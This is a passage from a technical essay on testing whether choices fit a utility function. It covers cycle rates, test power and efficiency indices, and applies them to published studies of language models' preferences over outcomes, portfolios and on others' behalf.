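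Win rates often don't determine which rankings are in the mixture. If a chooser follows ABC half the time and CBA the other half, every pair splits evenly. The same is true of a chooser who alternates between BCA and ACB, and of one who is indifferent and tosses a coin. More trials of the same kind won't distinguish these choosers. The two-thirds cycle is an exception. Its rates add up to exactly 2, so every ranking in the mixture must make two of the three statements true. Only ABC, BCA and CAB do so, and only equal shares of them give equal rates.

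A mixture may also mean that the chooser has no single set of preferences, even if each answer fits some ranking. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies the mixture model to people with damage to part of the frontal lobe, and its title describes this possibility well. If someone's ranking changes at random between choices, whether they prefer A to C depends on when they are asked. Fitting one set of utilities hides this instability. For example, a Bradley–Terry fit to the two-thirds cycle gives all three outcomes the same score, even though Jim's adviser had a strict ranking every time she chose.

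## How much a good fit shows: chance, prediction and degrees of failure

Suppose a researcher asks a model to choose once between each pair of three outcomes and finds no cycle. On the strong thesis, the hypothesis has survived a real test, because a cycle would have ruled out every utility function. But a model that chose at random would also show no cycle three times out of four.

Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2017), in *General revealed preference theory*, point out that a computer can find any violation of the no-cycle condition in finitely many steps. The hypothesis is therefore refutable in principle, but a particular experiment may have been unlikely to produce a violation. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, note that a pass may be a triumph for economic theory or a warning that almost any choices would have passed.

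Some checks are almost impossible for a model to fail. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of language models' preferences among films, repeats the same comparison ten times at a temperature of 0 and requires an average consistency of at least 95%. At that temperature the software always picks the highest-scoring token. If the prompt stays the same, then barring small numerical differences between runs, a model should pass whatever scores it gives the tokens.

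### Avoiding cycles by luck

With n options there are n(n−1)/2 pairs. If a coin decides each pair, there are 2^(n(n−1)/2) equally likely patterns of answers. Each strict ranking produces one pattern without a cycle, and two different rankings never produce the same pattern because they disagree about at least one pair. Every pattern without a cycle also comes from a ranking. The longest-route method gives it a utility function, and no two options can tie, because the chooser has taken one of them over the other. There are n! rankings, so the chance of avoiding every cycle is

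n!/2^(n(n−1)/2).

| Options | Pairs | Chance that coin tosses contain no cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 12% |
| 6 | 15 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 45 | about 1 in 10 million |

The chance falls quickly as options are added. For example, a sixth option can fit into a ranking of five in only six places, but the five coin tosses that compare it with the others can come out in 32 ways.

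With 500 outcomes, a chooser that tosses a coin will almost certainly fail the test, and so will one with a clear ranking and a little noise. Researchers therefore usually report how often three outcomes form a cycle, which happens 25% of the time with coin tosses. Mazeika and colleagues, for instance, estimate this rate from randomly selected triples.

This is also close to the highest rate possible in a long list. In every triple without a cycle, exactly one option beats both of the others. An option with w wins does this in w(w−1)/2 triples, and the total over all options is smallest when wins are spread as evenly as possible. For 500 outcomes, that minimum is almost three quarters of all triples, so at most about 25.2% can be cyclic. A rate of 5% is therefore about a fifth of the maximum.

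Even a rate far below 25% would not mean that the choices fit a ranking exactly. The 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so a rate of 1% would imply about 207,000 cycles. On the strong thesis, a single cycle is enough to refute the ranking.

A noisy chooser with stable utilities will also produce some cycles. Suppose the kayak beats the horse 80% of the time, the horse beats the ten dollars 70% of the time, and the rate at which the kayak beats the ten dollars follows the Bradley–Terry formula. If the researcher asks about each pair once, the answers will form a cycle about 11% of the time. A cycle rate of 11% would be clearly lower than coin-tossing would produce, but it would be no evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* compares the observed rate both with a fair coin and with answers simulated from the fitted Bradley–Terry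 scores, using the same pairs and the same number of answers per pair.

### Power against random choosers

The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a hypothesis when a particular alternative is true. The no-cycle test has a power of 25% against choices made by coin toss when there are three options, and 88% when there are five.

There is no such simple formula for budget data, so Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, used simulations. *A Note on the Power of Revealed Preference Tests with Afriat Inefficiency* (Sippel, 1996) describes the method. The researcher keeps the real prices and budgets, replaces the purchases with random ones, and checks whether they violate GARP. After many repetitions, the share of random data sets that violate GARP estimates the test's power.

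Suppose a shopper spends 10 a week on apples and pears. Apples cost 0.50 and pears 1 in the first week, and the prices are swapped in the second. If the shopper spends a share s of the first week's money on apples, the basket contains 20s apples and 10(1 − s) pears. At the second week's prices it would cost 5 + 15s, which is less than 10 if s is below one third. Likewise, the second week's basket would cost less than 10 at the first week's prices if the share spent on pears is below one third. The shopper therefore violates GARP only by spending less than a third of the money on the cheaper fruit in both weeks (exact ties aside). If the two shares are independent and random, with every value equally likely, this happens one time in nine. The test therefore has a power of only 11% against random choice, so passing it is very weak evidence that the shopper is maximizing a utility function.

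If the shopper had been richer in one week, able to buy any basket they could afford in the other and still have money left, the test would have had no power. The basket bought in the richer week would have been too expensive in the poorer week, so the two purchases could not have contradicted each other. This problem is common in national statistics because incomes tend to grow faster than relative prices change. In the 41 years of American consumption data that Sippel used, the budgets cross only once, between 1948 and 1949.

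A test with high power against random choice is only modestly useful, since few people expect a language model to choose at random. In *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026) study how many observations a researcher needs to detect a chooser who departs from utility maximisation by a given amount. They simulated shoppers choosing among four goods and found the sample size at which a test detected at least 90% of those who departed. The test for utility maximisation needed large samples to detect small departures, even though the simulated prices varied more than real ones usually do. They acknowledge that their theoretical guarantees are hard to apply, because the researcher has to know how sharply choices can respond to prices.

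In *Are consumers rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) reverse the burden of proof by starting from the hypothesis that the consumer behaves randomly. They accept approximate utility maximisation only if the data reject random behaviour. This prevents a weak experiment from counting as support for utility maximisation, although rejecting randomness leaves many other explanations.

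### Subtracting what a theory allows

Selten (1989), in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, analyses a measure that rewards a theory for being right and penalises it for being permissive:

m = r − a.

Here r is the share of cases in which the theory is right, and a is the share of all possible results that it allows. A theory that allows everything is always right, so r and a are both 1 and it scores 0.

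Suppose 90 out of 100 models avoid cycles among three options, and 60 out of 100 avoid them among five. A strict ranking scores 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15 in the first experiment and 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48 in the second. The ranking hypothesis scores higher in the second experiment, even though it fails more often there, because only 12% of the possible answer patterns contain no cycles, compared with 75% in the first.

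Selten also considers r/a and (r − a)/(1 − a). The second reverses the verdict, with 0.60 for three options and 0.55 for five. The first, r/a, gives very narrow theories too high a score. A theory that allows just one of the 1,024 patterns for five options, and is right about one model in a hundred, gets a ratio of about 10, twice that of the ranking hypothesis, but only 0.009 on Selten's measure, r − a. Selten proves that certain plausible axioms single out r − a, up to a change of scale. Beatty and Crawford apply the measure to panel data on consumers and conclude that it can lead to a radical reassessment of how well economic theory performs.

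The area a still depends on how one counts the possible results. Giving each result equal weight amounts to comparing the theory with choices made by coin toss, so the measure has the same limitation as Bronars's simulations.

### How badly a shopper fails

An exact test gives the same result for one small violation as for a thousand large ones. In 1973, Afriat proposed a measure of severity for budget data, which economists call the critical cost efficiency index. Economists calculate it by multiplying every budget by a number e between 0 and 1 before deciding which other baskets the shopper could have afforded. The index is the highest e below which no violation of GARP remains.

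*On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) gives an example that matches the two weeks above, with the quantities multiplied by ten. The shopper buys 4 apples and 8 pears in the first week and 10 apples in the second. Each basket costs 10. The second basket would have cost 5 in the first week, and the first basket would have cost 8 in the second week, so each purchase reveals a strict preference for the basket bought over the other. If we reduce the budgets to just under 8, the first basket is no longer affordable in the second week and the contradiction disappears, so the index is 0.8.

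Polisson and Quah (2024) explain what such a number means in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*. Whatever increasing, continuous utility function we assign to the shopper, in at least one week they could have reached the same utility for about 20% less. For some such function, the possible saving is no more than about 20% in any week. In the example, if the first basket is at least as good as the second, the shopper overspent in the second week, when the first basket cost 8. If the second basket is better, they overspent in the first week, when the second basket cost 5. The index reflects the smaller of these two losses.

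Echenique thinks it is misleading to say, as many empirical papers do, that such a shopper wastes 20% of their income. If the aim is to buy the same two baskets as cheaply as possible, the shopper could have swapped the weeks and paid 13 instead of 20, a saving of 35%. He also questions whether the index measures degrees of irrationality. He imagines two people who have the same two sets of preferences. Alice acts on one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period. Alice seems much more consistent, but both have an index of 0.8, because the index depends on the worst conflict and not on how often conflicts occur.

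### No perfect measure of fit

The index can also miss a violation. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (Chen, Lanier and Quah, 2024) gives an example, restated here with fruit. In the first week, apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, and a shopper buys 4 apples and 4 pears. In the second week, apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 5 pears. The shopper spends 12 each week. The second basket would have cost only 9 in the first week, so the first choice implies that the shopper strictly prefers the first basket. The first basket would have cost exactly 12 in the second week, so the second choice implies that the shopper finds the second basket at least as good. These purchases violate GARP, but any cut to the second budget, however small, removes the contradiction, so the index is still 1, the value for a perfect fit.

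Suppose the first basket had contained slightly fewer apples and slightly more pears, at the same total cost. It would have cost a little over 12 in the second week, so there would have been no violation. A measure that changes smoothly with the data must give these almost identical purchases almost identical scores, but a measure that is perfect only when GARP holds must give a perfect score to the changed purchases and not to the original ones. Chen and colleagues prove that no measure can do both for increasing, continuous utility functions. The Houtman–Maks index, which counts how many purchases one has to discard to satisfy GARP, is correctly one for the original purchases but drops to zero after even the slightest such change in the basket.

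*Revealed Rationality* proposes avoiding the problem by drawing prices at random from a continuous range. If the model also spends its whole budget each time and responds only to the current prices and income, exact ties have zero probability, so the index is 1 only if GARP holds.

There may be no best-fitting utility function. In the example from Chen and colleagues, every increasing, continuous function leaves some inefficiency, but another always leaves less. A similar problem arises in the Bradley–Terry model when a kayak wins every comparison. Raising its score always improves the fit, so the fitting program has to stop somewhere or penalise extreme scores. Researchers can restore a best fit by considering a narrower family of functions, but the answer then depends partly on the family they chose.

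### How close is close enough?

Economists often treat an efficiency of 0.95 as close enough to utility maximisation. Sippel tested this convention by running 1,000 simulations of random purchases on each of three data sets. Almost 90% of the random data passed at 0.95, and more than 97% passed at 0.90. An earlier study had found that 37 out of 38 people passed at 0.90 and called their choices highly consistent with utility theory, but random purchases would have passed about as often.

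The threshold for a close enough fit, such as 0.95 rather than 0.94, does not follow from any theorem. A shop that worries about losing money might set it by the largest loss it can accept. A researcher who wants evidence of utility maximisation should instead choose a threshold that random choosers rarely reach with the same budgets. Either way, the claim under test becomes that the chooser comes within a stated distance of maximising a utility function, rather than that they maximise one exactly, and whoever sets that distance has to justify it.

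### Accurate predictions from a rejected model

A fit can succeed by passing an exact test, predicting choices that the researcher held out, or beating a rival model. High accuracy on the held-out choices doesn't guarantee either of the other two successes.

A hypothetical model chooses between pairs of 30 outcomes, which fall into ten groups of three, ranked from best to worst. When the two outcomes come from different groups, the model picks the one from the better group 90% of the time. Within each group, it picks A over B, B over C and C over A, also 90% of the time. A researcher asks about every pair 20 times, gets tallies that match these rates exactly, and fits Bradley–Terry scores to all pairs except one.

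If the missing pair comes from two different groups, both outcomes have been compared with the same 28 others, and the one from the better group has been chosen more often. It therefore gets the higher score, and the prediction is right. If the missing pair is A and B from the same group, their records differ only in the comparisons with C, which is usually chosen over A but not over B. B therefore gets the higher score, and the prediction is wrong. Repeating this for all 435 pairs gives 405 correct predictions, or 93%.

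But no random utility model fits these answers. Within each group the three rates add up to 2.7, and the triangle inequality allows at most 2. Over the ten groups, the AI system makes 540 of 600 choices in the direction of the cycles, while a mixture of rankings would average at most 400. A check on random triples would probably miss the problem, because only 10 of the 4,060 triples (0.25%) have majority choices that form a cycle.

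Held-out accuracy is high because most pairs in a long list come from different groups and are easy to predict. Zhou and Ackerman set a minimum accuracy of 0.85 and took high accuracy, along with separate transitivity checks, as evidence of a single coherent ranking. The invented model would easily exceed that minimum, even though its scores predict every choice within a group incorrectly.

Low accuracy doesn't refute a utility function either. If a chooser's true utilities give it a 55% chance of picking one outcome over another, it will pick the less preferred outcome in a majority of 20 trials about a quarter of the time. Even someone who knew the true utilities would therefore mispredict many close pairs. Accuracy depends on how many such pairs the researcher includes, so two studies can report different accuracies for the same model.

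Detecting misfit requires comparing the observed win rates with those the model implies. Chawla and colleagues do this without choosing a particular formula for the noise. They calculate each item's average win rate against all the others, then find the best-fitting rule that predicts the chance of winning from the gap between two items' averages, requiring only that the chance never falls as the gap grows. This rule gives a baseline for how much inconsistency ordinary noise should produce. In the example with ten groups, A, B and C have the same average, so the baseline predicts an even split between any two of them. The observed rate is 90%, but in held-out accuracy this discrepancy appears only as a few wrong predictions.

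### Parameters and pairs

A flexible enough model can fit any data, so it helps to compare the number of fitted parameters with the number of pairs. The Bradley–Terry model has one score for each of the n outcomes, but adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the predicted win rates, so only n − 1 parameters are free. The Thurstonian model has a mean and a variance for each outcome. Shifting all the means equally, or multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive factor, doesn't change the win rates either, so 2n − 2 parameters are free.

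| Outcomes | Pairs | Bradley–Terry parameters | Thurstonian parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 18 |
| 144 | 10,296 | 143 | 286 |
| 300 | 44,850 | 299 | 598 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 499 | 998 |

With three outcomes, the Thurstonian model has more parameters than there are win rates, though it still can't fit a majority cycle. With 144 outcomes, as in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, there are 36 pairs for every parameter, and with 500 there are 125. The model's flexibility alone can't explain close agreement across that many pairs. Mazeika and colleagues ask about only some of the 124,750 pairs that 500 outcomes produce, so their ratio of pairs to parameters is lower.

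The same comparison shows why accuracy on the data used for fitting is misleading in small experiments. If coin tosses decide the three pairs among three outcomes, the best ranking reproduces all three answers 75% of the time and two of them otherwise, for an average accuracy of 92%. With 144 outcomes, ranking them by number of wins reproduces only about 55% of the coin-toss answers. Held-out accuracy is 50% in both cases.

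### Rivals that a fit should beat

The simplest alternative explanation is position bias. In the invented tallies for the kayak, the horse and the ten dollars, the model answered "A" 36 times out of 60, so a rule that always predicts "A" is right 60% of the time. A rule that always predicts the higher-ranked outcome is right 48 times, or 80%. The utilities predict these answers better than position bias does, but a better statistical model might combine both, with a utility for each outcome and one extra number for the advantage of being listed first.

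A model with several rankings is a harder rival for a single utility function. A mixture of three sets of Bradley–Terry scores for 500 outcomes has about 1,500 free parameters, so it should fit the original data better than a single set even if the extra rankings aren't real. The mixture therefore has to predict new answers better, and the comparison should use predicted probabilities as well as majorities. Suppose one outcome is chosen over another 90% of the time, and one model predicts 90% while a second predicts 60%. Both models predict the majority choice correctly, but over 20 typical answers the first gives the observed results a probability about 90 times as high as the second does.

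Word associations are even harder to rule out. A language model might choose whichever text contains more pleasant words. Each text would then have a fixed pleasantness score, so the choices would be transitive, a utility function would predict them perfectly, and no test for cycles could detect the rule. To distinguish this rule from a preference over outcomes, the researcher has to describe the same outcome in different words. "You receive a kayak" and "Nobody prevents you from receiving a kayak" describe nearly the same outcome, but the second contains a less pleasant verb. If the kayak ranks much lower when only its description changes, the fitted utilities reflect the wording rather than the outcome.

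The pleasantness rule also predicts choices about outcomes that the researcher left out of the fitting, which a list of 500 fitted utilities cannot do. If a handful of word scores predicts held-out pairs as well as the 500 utilities do, and also predicts choices involving new outcomes, the researcher has little reason to keep the longer list.

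## What tests on language models have found

Four studies have tested utility functions on language models. They tested different hypotheses on different options, and their results seem to conflict. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' choices come close to fitting one utility function, and Buchanan and Foster found that models rank financial portfolios with very few cycles. But Chawla and colleagues rejected a single noisy ordering for nearly every model and task they tried. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) rejected a single dollar-valued utility function for all six models they tested.

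| Study | Models | Options | Answers | Hypothesis at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 23 | 500 described outcomes | 20 for each selected pair | Each outcome has one normally distributed utility |
| Chawla and colleagues | 7 | 50 items in each of four tasks | Repeated answers on all 1,225 pairs per task, in eight versions | Each item has one score, with the same noise for every item |
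| Buchanan and Foster | 12 | 170 portfolios | 7,786 two-option prompts for each open-weight model | Choices meet six conditions and fit a quadratic utility function |
| Ford and colleagues | 6 | 43 flights, apartments and hotel rooms | 4,500 for each model | Each item has one dollar value to a described person |

### Cycles and gambles among 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues tested models released up to the end of 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They drew random triples of outcomes and estimated how often a model's choices would form a cycle. They measured capability by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The rate of cycles fell sharply as models became more capable, and was below 1% for the largest. The accuracy of the fitted utilities on held-out choices also rose steadily with scale.

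A cycle rate below 1% rules out choice by coin toss, which would give 25%. It is weaker evidence that larger models have more orderly rankings, because larger models also choose more decisively. Suppose three outcomes are spaced so that each is half a standard deviation of the noise above the next in utility, and the noise is normally distributed and the same for every pair. If a model answers once for each pair, its answers form a cycle 16% of the time. If the ranking stays the same but the noise falls to a quarter, the rate drops to about 0.05%. Larger models' lower cycle rates and more decisive choices may therefore both reflect the same drop in noise.

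To keep a utility function despite the remaining cycles, Mazeika and colleagues give up the assumption that a model's answers are free of noise.

*Utility Engineering* also tested whether the utilities extend to gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. It fitted a utility to each gamble as if it were any other outcome, then compared this with the average utility of the prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The mean error was smaller in more capable models. This was also true when a model had to judge the probabilities itself, where the error correlated at −0.68 with MMLU scores. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was roughly the weighted average of the utilities of individual Democratic candidates winning.

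This test is stricter than the ranking because it uses the sizes of the gaps between utilities. But a chooser can fail it and still maximise expected utility. Suppose someone always knows which option has the higher expected utility but presses the wrong key 5% of the time. They choose $100 over a 90% chance of $100 in 95% of trials, and choose that gamble over nothing in 95% of trials. A fit with equal noise places the gamble halfway between nothing and $100, although its expected utility is nine tenths of the way from nothing to $100. So someone could still defend the claim that the smaller models, which had larger errors, maximise expected utility by giving up the assumption that win rates measure the gaps.

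Another test used 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two end states. If one start leads to the good ending 70% of the time and the other 20%, and the endings have utilities of 1 and 0, the starts should have utilities of 0.7 and 0.2. Two numbers must therefore account for all four fitted utilities. The fit was better in more capable models. It was much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely, so fitted utilities can fail this test.

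### Models that always answer "A"

When asked to choose between two outcomes labelled "A" and "B", even capable models sometimes give the same letter after the outcomes are swapped. On pairs where neither outcome was clearly preferred, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model that has to pick one letter expresses indifference this way.

One example is a choice between a car and a sum of money, with the two options presented in both orders. When the sum was $3,000, GPT-4o answered "A" both times, so its choice depended on the order. It took the money in both orders at $10,000 and took the car at $1,000.

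Buchanan and Foster provide some support for this interpretation. When they gave models two identical portfolios labelled A and B, many models evidently favoured one letter. GPT-4o's score corresponds to choosing the same letter more than 99% of the time, while the most even-handed model, Llama 3.1 8B, split roughly 58 to 42.

But a model may also pick its favourite letter when it does prefer one of the outcomes. Suppose a model adds 6 to the score of whichever outcome is under A, and otherwise scores the kayak 2 higher than the horse. At a temperature of 1, it picks the kayak 99.97% of the time when the kayak is under A, and 1.8% of the time when it is under B. The average is 51%, which looks like indifference, but without the bonus for A the model would pick the kayak 88% of the time.

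Buchanan and Foster use a correction that would recover this preference. They take the log-odds of A against B in each order and halve the difference. Here the log-odds are 8 with the kayak under A and 4 with the horse under A, so the result is 2, the original gap in score. The correction requires the model's probabilities or a very large number of answers. With ten answers in each order, a researcher would usually see the model choose the kayak all ten times in the first order and never in the second.

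Averaging over both orders improves held-out accuracy, but it would do so whether GPT-4o answers "A" in both orders because it is indifferent or because option A gets a bonus. Smaller changes in the amount of money would help distinguish these explanations, since the steps from $3,000 to $1,000 and $10,000 are too large. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should choose $3,100 over the car in both orders. If it still answered "A" both times, a position bonus or incomplete preferences would be more plausible.

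These findings don't refute a utility function over outcomes, because a defender can drop the assumption that every answer reflects only the outcomes and add the same bonus for an option's position in every pair.

### Exchange rates between lives

The most striking results in Mazeika and colleagues are exchange rates. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. They did not obtain these figures by asking for a rate. They fitted utilities to outcomes with different numbers of people, then fitted a curve for each group X:

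U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of people and a and b are constants for that group. The exchange rate comes from finding the numbers at which two groups' curves have equal utility.

If two groups have the same a, their exchange rate is e^(d/a), where d is the difference between their b's. A rate of ten therefore needs a d of only 2.3 times a. Suppose a is 0.2, so that d is 0.46, and the noise in each comparison has a standard deviation of 1. The model then picks the favoured group 68% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal. But it also picks ten lives over one life from the same group only 68% of the time, so the extreme exchange rate is due as much to the small weight it gives to numbers as to the weight it gives to nationality.

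If a differs between groups, there is no single exchange rate between their lives. Suppose group X has a = 1 and b = 0, and group Y has a = 0.5 and b = 1. One life in X is then worth about 0.14 of a life in Y, but 100 lives in X are worth about 1,350 in Y. Which group has the higher utility would depend on how many people were at stake.

The logarithmic curve is a hypothesis that data can refute. Mazeika and colleagues say it often fits very well, and they drop any group for which the mean squared error exceeds 0.05. This is sensible for estimating rates, but the published rates therefore come only from groups that met this threshold. Similarly, their main analysis of how models discount future money leaves out models whose answers gave no consistent discount curve.

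They also note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people if asked outright, and they think the fitted rates reveal values that direct questions miss. That interpretation needs an independent check, and the simplest is to ask the model to choose between saving ten American lives and saving one Japanese life, with the options presented in both orders. If the rate is right, the answers should split about evenly. If the model nearly always saves the ten, the curve predicts wrongly in the case that makes the result alarming, and a defender would have to give up either the curve or the assumption that the wording meant the same thing in every comparison.

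### Rewording, translation and role-play

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes to the prompt alter the fitted utilities. In tests of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, they translated the questions into six other languages, altered punctuation and spacing, reworded the question, changed the option labels and placed the question after long software engineering logs. In every case they report high correlations between the resulting utilities. The means fitted at different temperatures had correlations above 0.99.

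The translations are useful evidence that a model doesn't merely pick the text with the more pleasant words, since translation replaces all the words. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a pleasant English word usually has a pleasant French equivalent.

High correlations can also hide many reversals. Suppose utilities have a standard deviation of 1 across outcomes, and rewording shifts each one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. The old and new utilities correlate at 0.98, but two outcomes that were 0.1 apart swap places more than a third of the time. The correlation is high because most pairs of outcomes in a list that runs from kayaks to asteroid impacts are much further apart.

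Asking the model to play a role makes a much larger difference. Mazeika and colleagues began prompts to Llama 3.3 70B with instructions such as "You are Joe Biden" and fitted utilities for each simulated politician. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. One model with fixed parameters therefore produced nearly unrelated utilities for two of the roles.

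Therefore, no single utility function over these texts can describe the model in every context. One function could still fit the model's answers when it has no assigned role, but anyone who claims this needs to say in advance which prompts count as the same context. Otherwise, they could attribute any later inconsistency to a change of role.

### Several orderings or a few uncertain items?

Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight models which of two jokes is funnier, which of two pedestrians a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The last two questions have correct answers, so a cycle in a model's answers to them can't reflect unusual but defensible values.

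They tested strong stochastic transitivity by ordering the items in each triple by average win rate and measuring how far the triple fell short of the condition. If the first item beats the second 80% of the time, the second beats the third 70% of the time, and the first beats the third only 75% of the time, the shortfall is five percentage points. They compared the average shortfall with that in 1,000 data sets simulated from their baseline, in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the gap between their average win rates.

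The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly all combinations of model and task. To check whether pooling different prompts caused this, they repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order, and the excess remained in all of them. Its median ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B on pedestrians. Both are statistically significant, but the first is small enough to ignore for most purposes.

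These results refute the hypothesis that each item has one score and that the same independent noise affects every item. They rule out the Bradley–Terry model, but not the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because the simulations give every item the same variance. Even a large excess wouldn't necessarily refute the Thurstonian model, since the earlier example with one very noisy outcome fits it exactly and still has a shortfall of 42 points.

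Chawla and colleagues report a more damaging example. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. If these are the true majorities, they form a cycle that no set of independent normal utilities can produce. But 50 items form 19,600 triples, so some apparent cycles will arise by chance among items that are nearly tied. The researcher would need to show that there are more apparent cycles than a Thurstonian fit predicts. A direct test of moderate stochastic transitivity would also help. The results include a measure labelled "MST", but it is a multiplicative discrepancy around each triple, not a test of that condition.

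The mixture of orderings that Chawla and colleagues propose usually predicts win rates on held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ordering, with the largest gains for pedestrians and half-lives. But they don't compare the mixture with a single ordering that has a separate variance for each option. Such an ordering could account for DeepSeek-R1 14B's confusion about Denver by giving that city a large variance.

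The two explanations predict different correlations between errors. If Denver's rank varies independently of other cities' ranks, a large variance for Denver is enough to explain the errors. If Denver and Detroit rise and fall together, independent utilities won't account for that correlation, but several orderings may.

In some cases the mixture doesn't explain the violations. For OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the fitted mixture puts almost all its weight on one ordering, yet the median excess shortfall is 7.7 points. The same happens for Gemma 4 31B on pedestrians, with an excess of 3.3 points. A single ordering with Bradley–Terry noise and occasional coin tosses always satisfies the strong condition, so something else must cause these violations. Rejecting one ordering with uniform noise is therefore not, by itself, evidence for several orderings.

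### Six conditions on portfolio choices

Buchanan and Foster used portfolios that they could vary precisely, with expected returns between 2% and 18% and standard deviations between 10% and 55%. The models had to complete the sentence "I choose Option" with a single letter, without writing out reasoning. For seven open-weight models, they read the letters' scores directly. For five proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, they mostly estimated each letter's probability from repeated answers.

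They scored each model from 0 to 1 on six conditions.

| Condition | What lowers the score | Range across 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answering with anything except a permitted letter | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Favouring one letter when the portfolios are identical | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Favouring a portfolio with a lower return and higher risk | 1.000 for all |
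| Transitivity | Choosing in a cycle | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | Never switching as a portfolio changes gradually from worse to better | 1.000 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Changing the odds between two portfolios when a worse third is added | 0.122 to 0.920 |

Some of these tests are easier to pass than their names suggest. The completeness score measures whether the model answers in the required format, so a model with no preference between two portfolios could still score 1 by always replying "A" or "B". The continuity test moves in steps from a portfolio the model likes less than a reference portfolio towards one it likes more. The model passes if its preference reverses somewhere along the way, even in one abrupt jump.

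The transitivity scores are better evidence. The researchers count only triples in which the first two choices imply an answer to the third, so random choices would score 0.5. After correction for position bias, eleven of the twelve models scored above 0.95, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. On the strong thesis, the few cycles refute the claim that the models that produced them rank the options exactly. A defender of that claim could attribute the cycles to sampling error in the proprietary models, but not in the open-weight ones, because the researchers read those models' scores for each answer directly. For the open-weight models, the defender would have to give up the assumption that position adds the same bonus in every prompt, or that separate prompts present the same options.

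The independence condition comes from choice models in which adding an option leaves the other options' scores unchanged. Suppose a language model chooses A over B at odds of 2 to 1. If the researcher adds C, which is clearly worse than both, the odds of A against B should still be 2 to 1. Gemma 4 31B scored lowest on this condition, at 0.122, which corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, with odds that changed by about 17%.

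This refutes the claim that one fixed set of scores, with the same noise on every menu, generates the choices, but it doesn't refute a ranking. If the odds of A against B move from 2:1 to 30:1, the model still chooses A more often. Buchanan and Foster therefore conclude that the ordering is fairly stable while the strength of preference is not. This is a problem for studies that infer the gaps between utilities from win rates, because adding a third option that nobody would want can change the inferred gaps.

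The researchers then fitted a much narrower hypothesis, in which the utility of a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ is

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²).

A positive β means that the model is averse to risk. A portfolio with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% has higher utility than one with a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10% if β is below about 0.0046. The estimates for all 12 models were positive, from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B, so Qwen should choose the first portfolio and Ministral the second.

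For the open-weight models, this formula explains between 89% and 98% of the variation in the gaps between scores, which is impressive for a function with only two parameters, one for preference and one for scale. But the formula isn't exactly right, because these scores contain no sampling noise, so an exact formula would explain all the variation. A defender can accept the formula as an approximation or allow a more flexible function.

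To check the method, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow the same formula with chosen values of β. Its choices then closely matched those targets. So a language model can follow such a utility function, and the procedure can detect when it does.

### How much someone would pay

Ford and colleagues tested a model's judgments about somebody else's preferences. They gave the model a short description of what a person wants in a flight, an apartment or a hotel room, then asked it for dollar amounts on that person's behalf. Some companies and researchers hope to use such answers to make recommendations. A failure on this test shows that the model's picture of the person is inconsistent, but it isn't direct evidence about the model's own preferences.

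The tests used two kinds of question. The first asks for the most the person would pay for an item. The second lists two items with prices and asks how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between the two. The hypothesis is that each item has one dollar value and that the benefit of buying it is this value minus the price.

Suppose a model estimates that a person would pay up to $700 for a hotel room that costs $500, and up to $760 for another that costs $600. The person would gain $200 from the first room and $160 from the second, so the second should have to become $40 cheaper to match the first. If the model instead estimates that the second room would match the first after becoming $30 more expensive, the answers to the two kinds of question favor different rooms.

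The six models included Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5. Each answered 300 questions 15 times, in nine groups defined by the type of item and the description of the person. The researchers rejected the hypothesis that a single set of dollar values could explain the answers in all nine groups for five models, and in four groups for Qwen 3.6 27B. The best possible values missed the average answers by 1.6% to 6.1% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and by 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. The researchers warn against reading too much into the difference between hotels and the other items, because the sets of questions had different structures.

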